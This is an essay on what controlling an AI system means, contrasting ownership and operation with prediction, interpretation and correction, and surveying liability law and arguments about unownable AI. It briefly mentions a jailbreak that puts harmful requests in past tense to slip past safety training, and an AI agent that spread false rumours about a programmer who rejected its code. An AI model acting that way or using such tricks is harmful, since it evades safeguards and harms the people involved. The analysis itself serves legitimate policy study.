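# Degrees of control over AI systems: owning and running a system versus predicting, interpreting and correcting what it does

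## What it means to control an AI system

Someone controls an AI system if they can get it to do what they intend, and can adjust or stop it when it does something else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, defines control in roughly this way. An owner with a little training can control most machines, but often not a large AI model. A company can train a model, own every right in it, keep the only copies on its own computers and be able to switch them all off, yet still be unable to predict how the model will act in an untested situation.

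Developers admit this themselves. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The statement appears on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes research on the models' inner workings. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will develop in training, and cannot give firm, quantified assurances that it will avoid a particular harmful one. These limits come from how people make the models.

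### How a trained model differs from a written program

A programmer who writes accounting software for a bank specifies in code what the software should do. For example, one line charges a fee to any account whose balance falls below zero. Anyone who wants to know why a customer paid the fee can find that line, read it and change it.

The developer of a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, trains it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model is a network of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the network produces nonsense. In training, the developer's software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word,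 and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. In a second stage the developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants and penalises the others. People therefore choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but the training process sets the weights. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrowing a phrase from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". When one of them summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, its makers do not know precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

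Still, the weights are a complete description of the model. Anyone with a copy can run it, retrain it, and find out how it responds to a particular message by feeding it that message. But they can't work out the response just by reading the weights. A weight of 0.37, for example, means that one neuron counts the signal from another at 0.37 of its strength. What that signal stands for depends on the earlier weights that produce it, and a large model has billions of weights. If the model has anything like a rule about fees, the rule isn't written on a line of its own. Explaining a model from its internal workings is known as interpretability. Elhage and colleagues, in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compared it to turning a compiled program, the instructions a machine runs, back into code that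 a person can read. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a model, unlike a compiled program, never had a readable version.

Researchers disagree about how unreadable a model's weights are. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that his field had been too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he audited in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function that a person can name, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

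The two percentages needn't contradict each other. Someone can know what every clerk in a ministry handles and still have no idea what the ministry will decide. Even the researchers with the best access don't act as though the problem is nearly solved. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long sought a full account of a model's mechanisms, has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A developer that has a model's weights can run and alter the model at will but can interpret only part of it.

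### Three kinds of control

People use "control" to mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. *Legal control* is the rights and duties the law gives someone over a system (title, licence, contract terms, liability). *Operational control*, which some writers call technical control, is the practical power to run, restrict, replace or shut down a system, and it comes from holding the weights, the machines and the permissions. *Behavioural control* is the ability to predict, interpret and correct what the system does.

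People who build infrastructure know well that legal control differs from operational control. Cruzes (2026), writing as a network engineer in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe the state of a system, decide what to do, check the decision and carry it out. A country can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty if, for example, it owns models and data but lacks the electricity, cooling or fibre to run them at scale. But Cruzes wants operators to observe the condition of data centres, networks and energy systems, and an operator could have all of that information and still not know why the model gave a customer bad advice.

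That missing knowledge is part of behavioural control. A bank, for example, might have a customer-service agent, an AI system that chats with customers and can take small actions, such as waiving a fee.

- The bank's staff can *predict* the agent if they can say beforehand whether it will waive an overdraft fee for a customer who mentions a bereavement.
- They can *interpret* it if they can explain, from the model's internal workings, why it waived the fee for one such customer and refused another.
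- They can *correct* it if, having decided that it is too generous, they can get it to stop, and it stays stopped.

Predicting, interpreting and correcting a system are also separate abilities. An employee who has read ten thousand of the agent's chats may predict what it does rather well with no idea of the mechanism. Engineers can train away a behaviour by penalising it, without ever learning what caused it.

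### One bank, two arrangements

Suppose that in arrangement (a) the bank rents its agent. The model stays on the developer's machines, and the bank's software sends each customer's message there over the internet and receives a reply. In arrangement (b) the bank downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own machines. In both arrangements the bank is the deployer, the party that puts the model to use, and another company is the developer, the party that trained it.

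| | (a) Rented over the internet | (b) Open weights on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Developer holds the rights in the model; bank has a service contract and duties to its customers | Developer sets the licence; bank has the rights the licence grants and the same duties to its customers |
| Operational control | Mostly the developer, who can update, restrict or withdraw the model; bank can limit what the agent may touch, or disconnect it | Mostly the bank, which can freeze, alter, replace or shut down its copy |
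| Predicting | Both, by testing; developer also knows the training data | Bank, by testing, on a version that stays the same |
| Interpreting | Developer, in part; bank sees only the replies | Bank, in part, if it has the specialists |
| Correcting | Bank, by instructions and filters; developer, by retraining | Bank, by instructions, filters and retraining |

These are two points on a longer scale. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their data and code and no restrictions. Some developers let customers who rent a model retrain it to a limited extent over the internet.

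Going from (a) to (b) changes almost everything in the operational row. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall published weights or make sure that anybody installs a later fix. So the bank no longer has to worry that its supplier will withdraw the model, but it also stops getting the supplier's repairs automatically. (How much power a developer keeps over a model that a customer is already using was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude.) Even the operational gain may be smaller than it looks. In TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control* (2026), Varun Sharma, who runs the technology company NEUVIOR, warns that a business can run a downloaded model in its own cloud and still depend on a supplier in important ways, for instance if the supplier keeps remote administration rights. He recommends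 that the business ask who can pause, patch, throttle or revoke the service.

The bank's ability to predict what the agent will do improves much less. It still has to test the agent, but it now has a fixed version to test. Under (a), a supplier may be able to alter the model's behaviour without the customer noticing, and last month's tests would then no longer describe the current model. The bank still doesn't know what went into the training. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves.

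The gain in interpretation is modest. While a model handles a message, its neurons produce numbers called activations, which anyone who runs the model can record. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English. One model describes the numbers, a second tries to rebuild them from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The team has released trained versions for popular open models, so a bank under (b) with the right staff could get some account of what was happening inside its agent when it waived the fee. That account may not be true, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful explanations. I doubt many banks would want to defend a decision on that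 basis, and in some lines of business they would have to defend it. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation and the opacity of models prevents their use.

Of the three abilities, holding the weights helps most with correction, because the bank can now retrain the model itself, though retraining may not produce the result it wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. A bank that retrained its agent to be gentler with grieving customers could cause the same errors without seeing any sign of them in its test results.

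### Whose control, over what

Knowledge of a system can also sit with someone who has no power over it. Companies and governments use red teams, people who attack a system on purpose in order to find its weaknesses, and some of these teams come from outside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that outside teams often have limited access and can still find things that insiders miss. They also mention a surprisingly cheap trick: putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. A tester who has tried this on the bank's agent can predict what the agent will do with such a request. The bank, if it has never tried, cannot, even with the weights on its own machines. The tester, for her part, can't change a thing. (Her knowledge has limits as well. A red team that finds no problem has not shown that there is none.)

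To say that a system is under control, one has to specify who controls it, which behaviour they control, and under what conditions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. They argue that one party may be in control while another has lost it in the same situation, and that losing control of a detail need not mean losing control of what matters more. The bank might cap fee waivers with a few lines of ordinary software, and so control the agent's spending, while having very little control over the advice it gives. Control also depends on conditions. Safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data, so a bank that tested its agent only in English knows less than it thinks about how the agent behaves with customers who use other languages.

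*Controllability* is the degree to which a given controller can get a system to behave as intended on a given range of tasks, and correct it when it does not. It is partial when the controller has only some of the abilities above, or has them only for some tasks and conditions. Nearly every case of interest is partial, so people can agree on all the facts about the bank and still disagree about whether it controls its agent.

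People disagree partly about which abilities control requires. Someone who can shut a system down may feel that this is enough. Amodei considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very capable, autonomous systems work. But he also lists economies among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail, which suggests that people can have some kind of control over a system without understanding much of how it works.

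Whether one ability can substitute for another depends on how much time there is to intervene. If an employee reviews each of the agent's letters before it goes out, the bank can stop a bad one, so it matters less that nobody predicted it. In a live chat, the reply reaches the customer within seconds. Switching the agent off after a bad reply prevents further mistakes but doesn't correct that one, so the bank relies much more on prediction.

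Finally, people disagree about whether control is all or nothing. Cruzes, Sharma, and Chin and colleagues approach control from network engineering, corporate purchasing and AI governance, and all treat it as a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues define control in a way that allows for degrees, but their definition of a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, sounds more like a threshold. Chin and colleagues report that some writers believe humans never had control of AI and so cannot lose it. That argument only works if control is all or nothing. If control comes in degrees, a bank that can disconnect its AI agent but cannot explain what the agent does has some control, and can lose it.

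## The view that whoever owns and runs the system controls it

On one common view, the people who decide how an AI system is built, released and used control it, whether or not they foresee each thing it does. For example, a bank cannot be certain what its customer-service agent will write next. But people chose the data and trained the model, and other people decided to release it. The bank's staff put it in front of customers, gave it the power to waive fees and decided that nobody would read its replies before they were sent. The staff could reverse their decisions the same day.

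Control rarely requires foresight of details. A casino does not know where the ball will land, but it controls the roulette table because it chose the wheel, sets the maximum bet and can close the table. Air Canada did not know that the chatbot on its website would tell a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Sunayana Rane notes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that courts have had little sympathy for the idea that an AI system should answer for itself. Accepting that idea would let the system's makers escape liability and leave victims with a defendant that nobody can punish.

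### The people behind the model

Jerrold Soh, a legal scholar in Singapore, thinks the word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion. Soh (2023), in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, borrows from social psychology the idea that people tend to explain someone's behaviour by that person's character and overlook the situation. They do this even with objects. In a 1977 English case about a cricket club whose balls kept landing in the neighbours' gardens, one judge described the balls as "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens", although players had hit them there. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a headline said that a self-driving Uber had killed a woman, which blamed the car and left out everyone who had built it or was running it.

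This can affect who wins a case. For about a decade, judges in England and Australia disagreed about whether Google "publishes" the defamatory material that its search engine turns up. They tended to say that it does not when they described the results as the work of software, without human input, and that it does when they stressed that Google's staff had designed the software to produce exactly such results. Soh accepts that the facts differed too, for instance in whether Google had received a complaint. The European Parliament changed its mind similarly. In 2017 it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. By 2020, although the technology had not become less sophisticated, as Soh notes, the Parliament held that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

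Soh argues that a model's character is nothing more than its formula, which stays fixed until somebody runs the training again. He grants that the formula of a large network is opaque but denies that this makes the network autonomous. A country's legal system is opaque to most of its citizens, and even the best lawyers often fail to predict it, yet nobody concludes that it is a person. Soh would therefore require a developer who pleads that its system acted independently to prove it. The court would then identify everyone who shaped the system's behaviour and, where possible, divide liability according to how much each contributed.

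Soh limited his argument to the systems of his time, and it rested partly on the claim that they could not go beyond what people had programmed them to do. That claim is now out of date. His example, a program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, cannot propose a law against violent crime, but a current chatbot can draft one in a minute. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that today's AI agents make countless decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, in pursuit of goals that don't exactly match the user's or the developer's. Soh's point about where the weights come from still holds, because people still choose the data, the rewards and the permissions. But that point shows that people cause what a system does, not that they control it. The batsman caused the ball to land in the garden, but whether he controlled where it landed depends on how well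 he bats.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, makes a similar case as an engineer. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he points out that a model does not decide which data it can reach, which tools it can use or whether it may act without approval. If the model inside a coding agent writes a command that would wipe a database, the command runs only if somebody gave the agent permission to run it. Buytaert would therefore place responsibility on whoever controlled the relevant choice. For an open-weight model that means several parties:

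- The developer answers for training, testing and the decision to release.
- The website that hosts the files answers for checking them and for what it tells people about their origin.
- The company that builds a product answers for its permissions, approvals and logs.
- Users answer for deliberate misuse.

He compares this with road safety. Carmakers certify that their cars meet a standard, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

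Buytaert's version is more defensible than the simple one, but it implies more than one controller. Under arrangement (b), where the bank runs a downloaded model, the developer chose how to train and release it, and the bank chooses what the agent may access. Each controls an opportunity to prevent harm. An engineer at the bank who could have capped the agent's fee waivers had such an opportunity even if she saw no need for a cap.

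### Tigers, dogs and gas cylinders

Courts have dealt with unpredictable property for centuries, most obviously with animals. The traditional rule in England and America distinguishes wild animals from domestic ones. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls a visitor, which means they must pay however carefully they built the cage. Someone who keeps a dog is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim usually has to show that the owner was careless. Legislatures in many places have changed the rule for dogs. Under the traditional rule, a wild animal's unpredictability is a reason to hold its keeper liable, while a dog owner's liability depends a good deal on what the owner could predict.

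If courts treated AI agents the way the law treats tigers, a company that deployed one would pay for whatever harm it did. If they treated them as dogs, the company would pay without proof of carelessness only once it had reason to know of that model's dangerous tendencies. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, is the closest proposal to the tiger rule. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, placed on a single responsible operator.

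Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School also compares AI agents to animals, but draws a different lesson. In a July 2026 *Harvard Gazette* interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he rates agents by how domesticated and how dangerous they are. He calls Air Canada's chatbot a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had a clear owner. Military systems are pitbulls, dangerous but owned. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code was a fox, a fairly harmless nuisance that belonged to nobody. A wolf would be an agent that can empty someone's crypto wallet and has no clear owner.

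Weinstock does not suggest applying the tiger rule to his wolves, and it would not help much, because the rule applies to a keeper and his worry about wolves is that there is nobody to sue. He would rather draw ownerless agents into the system. For example, a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a collar naming its owner. His idea of domesticity conflates having a responsible owner with being controllable, though a pitbull with a registered owner may still ignore every command.

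French law has a doctrine that fits AI more closely, because it makes liability depend on control. Wagner (2012), in *Custodian's Liability*, explains that under this doctrine a person must pay for the damage caused by an object in their custody (*garde*), regardless of fault. Courts treat whoever has the use, direction and control of the object as its custodian, and they presume that this is the owner. The owner can escape liability by showing that custody had passed to someone else, according to *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a course text from the Université d'Orléans. In the leading case, from 1941, a thief stole a doctor's car and drove it into a postman. France's highest civil court held that the doctor no longer had custody of the car, so owning it was not enough to make him liable. Technical incompetence, however, does not free a custodian from liability, as a French book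 extract from the publisher Éditions ENI notes.

The doctrine is more complicated for things that have their own energy. A gas cylinder can explode even when a delivery driver is handling it properly. French lawyers divide custody in two in such cases. The driver has custody of the cylinder's behaviour (*garde du comportement*) and is liable for dropping it. According to another text from the Université d'Orléans, the manufacturer remains the custodian of its structure (*garde de la structure*), and so is liable for a fault inside it. Louisiana took its idea of custody from the French code, and its courts have used the distinction against owners. In *Ross v. La Coste De Monterville* (1987), the court reasoned that an owner who hands over a thing with a structural defect keeps custody of its structure.

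Custody of an AI system is hard to divide between the developer, for the model's structure, and the deployer, for its behaviour. Suppose the bank's agent tells a customer to ignore a court summons. Under this division, the bank should pay if its staff had connected the agent to the wrong documents, and the developer should pay if the fault lay in the weights. But somebody would have to find out which it was. An engineer can examine the fragments of a burst cylinder, whereas even the people who made a model often cannot yet explain a single reply from its weights. The two causes may not even be separable, since the weights and the bank's instructions produce every reply together, and under (b) the bank may have retrained the weights as well.

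### A control test that turns on updates

European law will soon use a test that avoids some of this difficulty. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and DataGuidance noted in 2024 that one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable, without proof of fault, if its product is defective and injures someone. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

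A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence makes less sense for software that the maker keeps changing than for a toaster, which the maker no longer controls once it is sold. The directive therefore removes the defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause is within the "manufacturer's control".

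A manufacturer has control, in this sense, when it adds components to the product or modifies it, or allows someone else to do either. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, even if it never has. A developer that could have fixed a dangerous fault but didn't cannot defend itself by saying that the model was safe when it was released.

This suits a rented model well. Under arrangement (a) the developer can change the model whenever it likes, and it remains in control for as long as it can. Arrangement (b) is harder. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make the bank install it, and courts will have to decide whether that amounts to an ability to supply updates. The bank may also become a manufacturer. This happens to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service, and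 retraining a model could be such a modification. (The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.)

The directive provides compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A bank customer who merely loses money because of the agent's bad advice would need a different kind of claim.

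Liability depends on what could have been known about a defect as well as on who can update the product. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the product's launch or while the product was in its control. Member states may restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so a developer's own ignorance is not enough. The exception could nonetheless become large for products that their makers understand as poorly as they do AI systems, depending on what counts as discovering a defect. Someone who sends a model enough messages can discover that it gives dangerous medical advice without discovering why. If courts accept this as discovery, the exception stays small.

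### What an owner has to foresee

Where strict liability does not apply, someone who suffers accidental harm usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused the damage. The defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Rane argues that AI makes this requirement very hard to apply. People are fairly good at anticipating each other because they have similar bodies, upbringings and ideas of what is normal, but the intuitions they rely on to do this mislead them about AI. No human who ran an office vending machine would fill it with tungsten cubes, she writes, but Claude did when Anthropic put it in charge of one. In another of her examples, a system that seemed excellent at recognising wolves in photographs had learned to recognise snow instead.

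If nobody could reasonably have foreseen what a system did, nobody was negligent, no matter who owned it. Developers are best placed to foresee what a system will do, since they can test it at length, but Rane thinks they have little incentive to run such tests, because a test that finds a fault also creates evidence that the developer knew about it. She proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could well harm someone. A developer could overcome these presumptions by publishing thorough studies of its model's behaviour and providing evidence from independent testers.

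Rane may make foresight sound more demanding than it is. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact event. Soh thinks it obvious that errors in building or deploying AI can hurt people, and Rane herself says that developers know to expect the unexpected. A bank that lets an AI agent talk to thousands of customers can foresee that some will get bad advice, which is enough to require some precautions. But to decide which precautions are reasonable, the bank needs a rough idea of which mistakes the agent makes and how often. A casino has this knowledge about its roulette wheel, but the bank has to get it by testing, even if it owns the model.

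The duty to explain a decision is more demanding. Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with this duty often lacks the evidence to meet it. One example is a lender that rejects an application because of an AI-assisted credit score. The decision came from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, and several companies may each know about one part. The lender's logs may record the model's inputs and outputs, but not the version running, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the passing score. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to reconstruct the decision.

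Better contracts and records would solve much of this. With a complete log, the bank could establish which version of the model produced a decision, and perhaps run it again, but it still would not know why that version gave that application that score.

A law that holds only the owner or operator responsible can also blame the wrong person. Soh mentions the "moral crumple zone", a human who has little control over a complex system but takes most of the blame when it fails. Rane describes a recent case over a fatal crash in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in when Autopilot made its mistake, but the jury was not persuaded.

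### What exactly is owned

This view assumes that there is something definite to own. The obvious candidate is the model's weights, but their legal status is uncertain. Copyright protects what human authors create, and an automatic process sets the weights, so it is doubtful whether copyright covers them. A similar question arose in patent law when Stephen Thaler applied for patents around the world on inventions he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. England's Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2021, and the majority, in Soh's summary, found no rule that the owner of a machine owns what the machine invents. Weights are not inventions, and the case does not settle who owns them, but it suggests that owning the computers that produced them is a weaker basis for claiming them than a developer might hope.

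Trade secrecy offers better protection, and Rane complains that it already extends too far in AI. The product liability directive allows courts to order disclosure of a trade secret as evidence, but they can then take measures to keep it confidential. Trade secrecy covers valuable information only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer's legal control depends on its operational control of the files. Once the developer publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, and it has only the licence to rely on. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licence terms may bind only people who agreed to them.

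Even if it were clear who owned the weights, it might not be clear which system had acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose Claude app offers to speed up the internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model from another company and sends out a cluster of small Qwen models, which use a mapping service with AI agents of its own. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. The logs record that something calling itself Claude approved one of the changes, but nobody claims it as theirs. Anthropic may own Claude's weights, but it was the householder who asked for faster internet, and the householder doesn't know what happened.

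Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each action of an AI to a human or company behind it, much as banks verify their customers' identities. Thick identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification is difficult because such a unit could be a model, one running copy of it, a single conversation or a whole swarm. The view that owners are in control requires only thin identification. Arbel and colleagues believe this won't be enough, because even careful owners often won't know what their agents are really pursuing, and watching every step would defeat the purpose of having agents. They write that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, nobody would want a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable.

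They propose a new kind of company, which they call an A-corp, that humans own and AIs run. It would have its own property, which it could lose in a lawsuit, and a digital certificate would link each of its official acts to its owners. This depends on AI agents responding to lawsuits and fines roughly as a profit-seeking firm does, which is a large assumption. But the proposal is awkward for the view that owners are in control even if nobody ever adopts it. "Owns and runs" sounds like one condition, and in an A-corp the humans would do the owning while AIs did the running. (Some writers go further and claim that nobody can truly own a sufficiently advanced AI.)

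### Paying for harm without controlling it

A good reply to many of these objections is that the law can make someone liable for a system without assuming that they can predict, interpret or correct it, just as a tiger's keeper can be liable without understanding tigers. In Austria, according to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*, the owner of a vehicle is liable for an accident even when an AI system was steering. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a forerunner of the 2025 study, recommended strict liability for whoever is best able to control and manage the risk. Under the new directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

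This seems right about who should pay. It also gives owners a reason to use the power they have. If the bank has to pay for every harmful reply, including those nobody could have foreseen, it will think harder about which tasks to give the agent and whether to use it at all.

But if someone can be liable without behavioural control, their liability is not evidence that they have it. Austrian law holds the owner liable without assuming that the owner was steering. Managing a risk is also different from controlling the thing that creates it. The bank could manage its risk by buying insurance, and the agent would still give the same advice.

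Liability can only encourage people to do what they are able to do. The tiger's keeper can thicken the bars, and a bank that can't tell which of its agent's replies will go wrong can still limit the agent to simple questions or switch it off. The bank keeps these powers even if someone calls the agent autonomous. They may be all the control anyone needs over an agent that only waives small fees, but if the agent advises people on their mortgages, the bank would also have to know something about what it is going to say.

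## The view that control requires prediction and understanding

On a stricter view, the bank controls its mortgage agent only if it can predict the agent's decisions and understand how the agent reaches them, regardless of the contract's terms and who can switch the agent off. Knowing something about what the agent will say is not enough. Taken to its conclusion, this view implies that nobody will control, or even own, a sufficiently advanced AI.

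### Checkers, bottles and elevators

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, argued that humans cannot always step in and change what a machine does just because humans built it, as many people assumed at the time. The most impressive learning machines then played checkers, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that the program was no longer under its maker's completely effective control.

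Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he feared that they would understand it too late. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production, and by then he has a large stock of bottles that he can't sell. He could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months. Wiener compared people in this situation to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies.

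This is a good argument against relying on an off switch alone. But it doesn't show that the factory owner had to predict the production of every bottle, since checking weekly sales figures would have saved him. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. So he allowed for two ways to stay out of trouble, intervening in time or getting the purpose right, and neither requires predicting each thing the machine does.

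Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies a similar idea to blame. He starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls, which means she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that burned normally is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

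A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no manual of this kind. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer built the elevator properly and could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building did anything wrong. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible for what it did. He thinks such gaps will widen as programmers turn from "coders", who can inspect every line of their code, into creators of "software organisms", which they can only test. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, some errors are unavoidable and earlier tests go out of date.

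A bank that runs a downloaded model can freeze its weights, so the last of these problems need not arise, though the model is as hard to interpret as any network Matthias had in mind. His argument is weaker in a footnote about statistics, where he writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This standard is too strict. It should be enough to foresee the kind of harm, as in negligence cases. A manufacturer who knows that her elevator will strand somebody about once a year can fairly be held responsible for selling it without a warning. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. The remaining gap in responsibility covers harms of a kind, or at a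 rate, that nobody could have discovered beforehand.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has turned the worry into a claim of impossibility. The argument of Yampolskiy, in *Unownability of AI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To own an intangible thing such as an AI, a person must control it.
2. To control an AI, a person must be able to predict its decisions and understand how it makes them.
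3. Nobody can do either for a sufficiently advanced AI.
4. So nobody controls such an AI, and nobody can own it.

He also mentions other obstacles to ownership. For example, thieves can copy a model by studying its answers, and a model that keeps rewriting itself may soon not match any description its owner could give to the police. His conclusion is more cautious than the title suggests. He calls ownership "difficult if not impossible" to establish and leaves the matter to each country's law. But the argument from control would matter most if it worked, because it would apply even to a model that nobody had stolen or altered.

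*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof by contradiction for the prediction part of step 3. If a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, an AI that is by definition smarter than any person, she could make the same decisions herself by doing whatever she predicted it would do. That would make her as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict all its decisions. Yampolskiy also argues that people could not fully understand an advanced AI's complex decisions, because its explanations would be either too simplified to be accurate or too complicated for anyone to follow.

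### Owning without controlling

Step 1 is the easiest to reject. Yampolskiy cites only one guide to intangible property to support it, and ordinary ownership has many counterexamples. People own horses that bolt, and a shareholder can own a whole company without being able to predict what its staff will do next week or understand the chemistry behind its products. The French doctor whose stolen car hit a postman had lost control of the car but still owned it. Wiener remarks that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who legally owned him.

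Owning something intangible does require control in one sense. Under international accounting standards, a company controls an intangible asset if it can collect the benefits and restrict other people's access to them. A publisher can control a novel in this sense with no idea how readers will interpret it, and a developer that keeps its weights on its own machines likewise controls them. But step 2 is about predicting and understanding, so the argument seems to work only because "control" changes meaning between the first step and the second.

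Yampolskiy adds that nobody can claim a natural right to own an outcome they could not foresee. People who win the lottery would disagree.

If step 1 fails, an AI can have an owner, but this doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which is more important. The owner might be in the Roman's position.

### What the proof leaves open

Someone who holds a model's weights can predict its answer without being as clever as the model. She can run a copy on the same message, under the same settings, and see the answer before the customer does. The proof leaves out this method because it assumes that the only way to predict a decision is to be clever enough to work it out. Running a copy helps less with an agent that acts in the world, because she can't copy everything the agent will encounter. It also helps only if she can recognise a bad answer when she sees one.

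The proof also does not explain why the bank finds its agent hard to predict, because it applies only to systems smarter than any person. Unpredictability does not require intelligence, as a roulette wheel shows. The agent is hard to predict because nobody can interpret its weights, which would be true even if it were unintelligent. Better interpretability could reduce that difficulty, though it could not overcome the limit in Yampolskiy's proof if the proof is sound.

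The proof also concerns *every* decision. In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, and the term honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing character much smarter than himself.)

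A thought experiment on the same page makes the difference precise. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you are in more trouble than you realised, but the same move from RandomBlue encourages you. You therefore know that Deep Blue's moves are aimed at winning, which is information that no list of probable moves contains.

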